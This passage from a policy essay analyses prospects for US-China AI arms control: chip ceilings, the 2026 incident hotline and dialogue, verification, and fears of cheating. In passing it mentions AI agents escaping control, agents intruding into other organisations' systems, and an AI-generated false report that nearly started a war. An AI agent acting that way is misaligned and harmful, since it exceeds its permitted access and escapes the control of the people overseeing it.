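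Even two governments that both wanted a limit would have to choose its form. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the United States has a million advanced chips and China has 250,000:

| Agreement | American chips | Chinese chips | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 4 to 1 |
| Each cuts by 20% | 800,000 | 200,000 | 4 to 1 |
| Each may have up to 500,000 | 500,000 | 250,000, rising to 500,000 | 2 to 1, falling to 1 to 1 |

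The United States would probably prefer equal cuts, which would preserve its advantage, and China would prefer equal ceilings, which would let it catch up. New START could set equal ceilings because the American and Russian arsenals were already about the same size.

An agreement with unequal terms may not last. In 1922 the Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States and to Britain. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. China has a similar complaint about joint nuclear reductions with the United States and Russia, and Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called such negotiations neither fair nor realistic at this stage.

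### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other when something goes wrong, but they have not publicly agreed to anything as ambitious as these proposals.

The talks grew out of a series of summits in 2026. In Beijing in May, Trump and President Xi Jinping endorsed a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their governments' accounts and found that the phrase meant different things in each. She called the ambiguity useful because it let Washington advertise deals and Beijing a doctrine.

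Before Xi visited Washington in September, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, and American officials proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. The summit produced an agreement on this and on regular talks. The American terms are in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes them beside the Chinese ones:

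| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warnings | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |

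The governments differed most over the name. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and its own texts still use "artificial intelligence". The difference hardly matters for a hotline, but treaty negotiators would have to settle whether a rule about "super intelligence" covered every AI system or only ones far more capable than people.

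Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what the two sides would tell each other. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash would count as one, and who on each side would answer.

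The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, in a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the talks to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Earlier he had suggested discussing AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

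Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says they agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says Xi also wanted the two countries to communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported pledges of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

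The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. "Problem is, it may be too super," he said of the technology. He had been reluctant to add guardrails as recently as September. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody had said what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

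Their dispute over chips continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department announced new limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Bessent said that American AI companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He was thus leading the talks on shared risks while defending measures to hold China back. That isn't necessarily inconsistent, since the superpowers also negotiated while they competed, but it gives Beijing a reason to question the purpose of the talks.

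### Is a hotline arms control?

Lonergan argues in War on the Rocks (2026) that the dialogue and the incident channel are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid a war neither wants. She says they are not arms control because they restrain neither country's AI development, leave the balance of power unchanged, and include no verification or enforcement.

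Rival states have agreed to such measures before. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972 the two navies agreed on rules to prevent incidents at sea. In 1987 the governments agreed to open centres for exchanging warnings about nuclear risks, and since 2013 these centres have also covered cyber incidents. President Obama used the system in October 2016 to warn President Putin about election interference.

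These measures are easy to abandon. Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under one European agreement in 2023, the year after it invaded Ukraine. But a government that suddenly stops complying at least gives the other side some early warning. Lonergan also warns that holding talks can become an end in itself.

AI gives the two countries a new reason to want a hotline. Lonergan cites a false, AI-generated intelligence report that reportedly almost started a war between them during the American operation against Iran in the spring. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, considered what might happen if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents had got into other organisations' websites. He saw no clear way for one government to assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

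A hotline would help somewhat in such a case. Suppose an American company's agents break into a Chinese power company's computers. An American official could call Beijing, say which company runs the agents and promise to stop them. If the intrusion ended within minutes, the Chinese government would have some evidence that the official was telling the truth. But a government that had ordered the attack could make the same call and blame a malfunction. The explanation would be easier to believe if the two countries had already agreed on what records a company must keep and show after an incident.

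A hotline would not slow a race to run more copies. Lonergan doubts that either country would now accept an agreement that would slow it. New START has expired, cheating on an AI agreement would be hard to detect, and governments are reluctant to limit a technology whose military value they cannot yet judge. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution also thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He adds that Trump may feel free to approve talks because he is confident that the United States is ahead.

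### Would China cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg go further and argue that an AI treaty would harm the United States even if China signed it. Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They expect China to cheat. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies didn't. They also think China wants limits because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up.

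They cite as evidence Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other governments knew about and did not punish, and a poor Soviet and Russian record on arms control. They also mention Anthropic's report that a Chinese state-sponsored group used its model in 2025 to try to spy on about thirty targets, and that perhaps four of the attacks succeeded. China's premier had proposed a new international organisation for AI only months before. But spying doesn't violate an arms control treaty, and the United States spies too.

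The record on cheating is mixed. The Soviet Union secretly built a huge biological weapons programme while party to a treaty that had no inspectors, but Russia seems to have kept roughly within New START's limits even after inspections stopped. Dodge and Hochberg are right that concealment is easier in a country without a free press or independent courts. An American violation would be more likely to leak, so the United States would need stricter checks on China than China would need on the United States. But China would have to accept those stricter checks on its own territory.

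The claim that a lagging country will want limits doesn't fit China's refusal to limit its own, much smaller nuclear arsenal. China would presumably welcome an AI agreement that held back the leader but oppose one that kept China behind. Its support for AI rules in general is therefore weak evidence that it would sign, or keep, any particular treaty.

Dodge and Hochberg consider verification almost impossible because the same model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack. (They disclose that Claude 4.7, an AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument.) They conclude that computing time, weights and talent cannot be inspected or capped. This is largely true of weights and talent. But they prefer to deny China advanced chips, including rented ones and those already sold, and officials could enforce that only by finding out where the chips are and who uses them. If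 American officials can do that well enough to enforce an embargo, inspectors with access to data centres should be able to do it at least as well for a treaty.

Good faith also matters less to arms control than the argument assumes. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state willing to cheat still keeps an agreement if it is likely enough to be caught and would lose enough as a result. American negotiators in the Cold War did not trust Moscow, and they designed inspections accordingly. The dispute over China's intentions would matter most for promises that nobody can check, such as a promise to delete a file.

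### Chinese positions

Chinese officials present their country as a supporter of international rules. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in October that China and the United States had the ability and responsibility to govern AI well together. He wanted them to "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). A foreign ministry spokesman called the two countries' AI dialogue an "important pathway" and said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

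These statements commit China to very little. Rules and standards could mean limits on chips or only a shared list of safety tests. A UN process would also include many countries that have no leading AI developers and would like to share in the technology. Dodge and Hochberg see China's proposed organisation as an attempt to write the rules itself and spread American technology to China and its allies. The organisation could also appeal to governments that dislike a US-led group.

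Chinese commentators have their own doubts about American motives. Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage risks jointly while it keeps its technological advantage. Boudreaux and colleagues find a similar objection in Moscow's response to the Baruch Plan. Cui's description of American policy seems fair, since Bessent has openly defended both aims.

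### What a limited agreement could cover

McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, is more hopeful about modest agreements. He argues that Cold War rivals accepted limits for practical reasons, without being friends, and that great powers could likewise agree to avoid the least safe forms of AI development. The later summits of 2026 give his argument some support, since both governments have at least agreed that some of the risks are shared.

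Rival states could start by agreeing to share information. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles, even in tests. AI powers could similarly announce very large training runs, or the release of a model that had crossed an agreed threshold in testing. No state would have to stop anything, but each would reveal something about its progress, and companies would object to telling a rival country about a model before telling their customers.

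China and the United States might also cooperate against outsiders. If both governments used the same test for whether a model helps people make biological weapons, they could agree to bar companies from publishing the weights of any model that failed. China would have to restrain companies that have won users by publishing their weights, and the United States would have to apply the same rule to its own companies. Compliance would at least be easy to check, because anyone can see whether a company has put a file online.

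McNamara also borrows a Cold War idea called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, in which one side takes a small conciliatory step, announces it, and invites the other to match it. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. Within months he signed a treaty banning such tests, though the United States and the Soviet Union had been discussing one for years. Each country could detect the other's atmospheric tests from far away. If a president announced a ceiling on running copies, China would have to trust that the United States was keeping to it, unless he also let Chinese inspectors count the chips.
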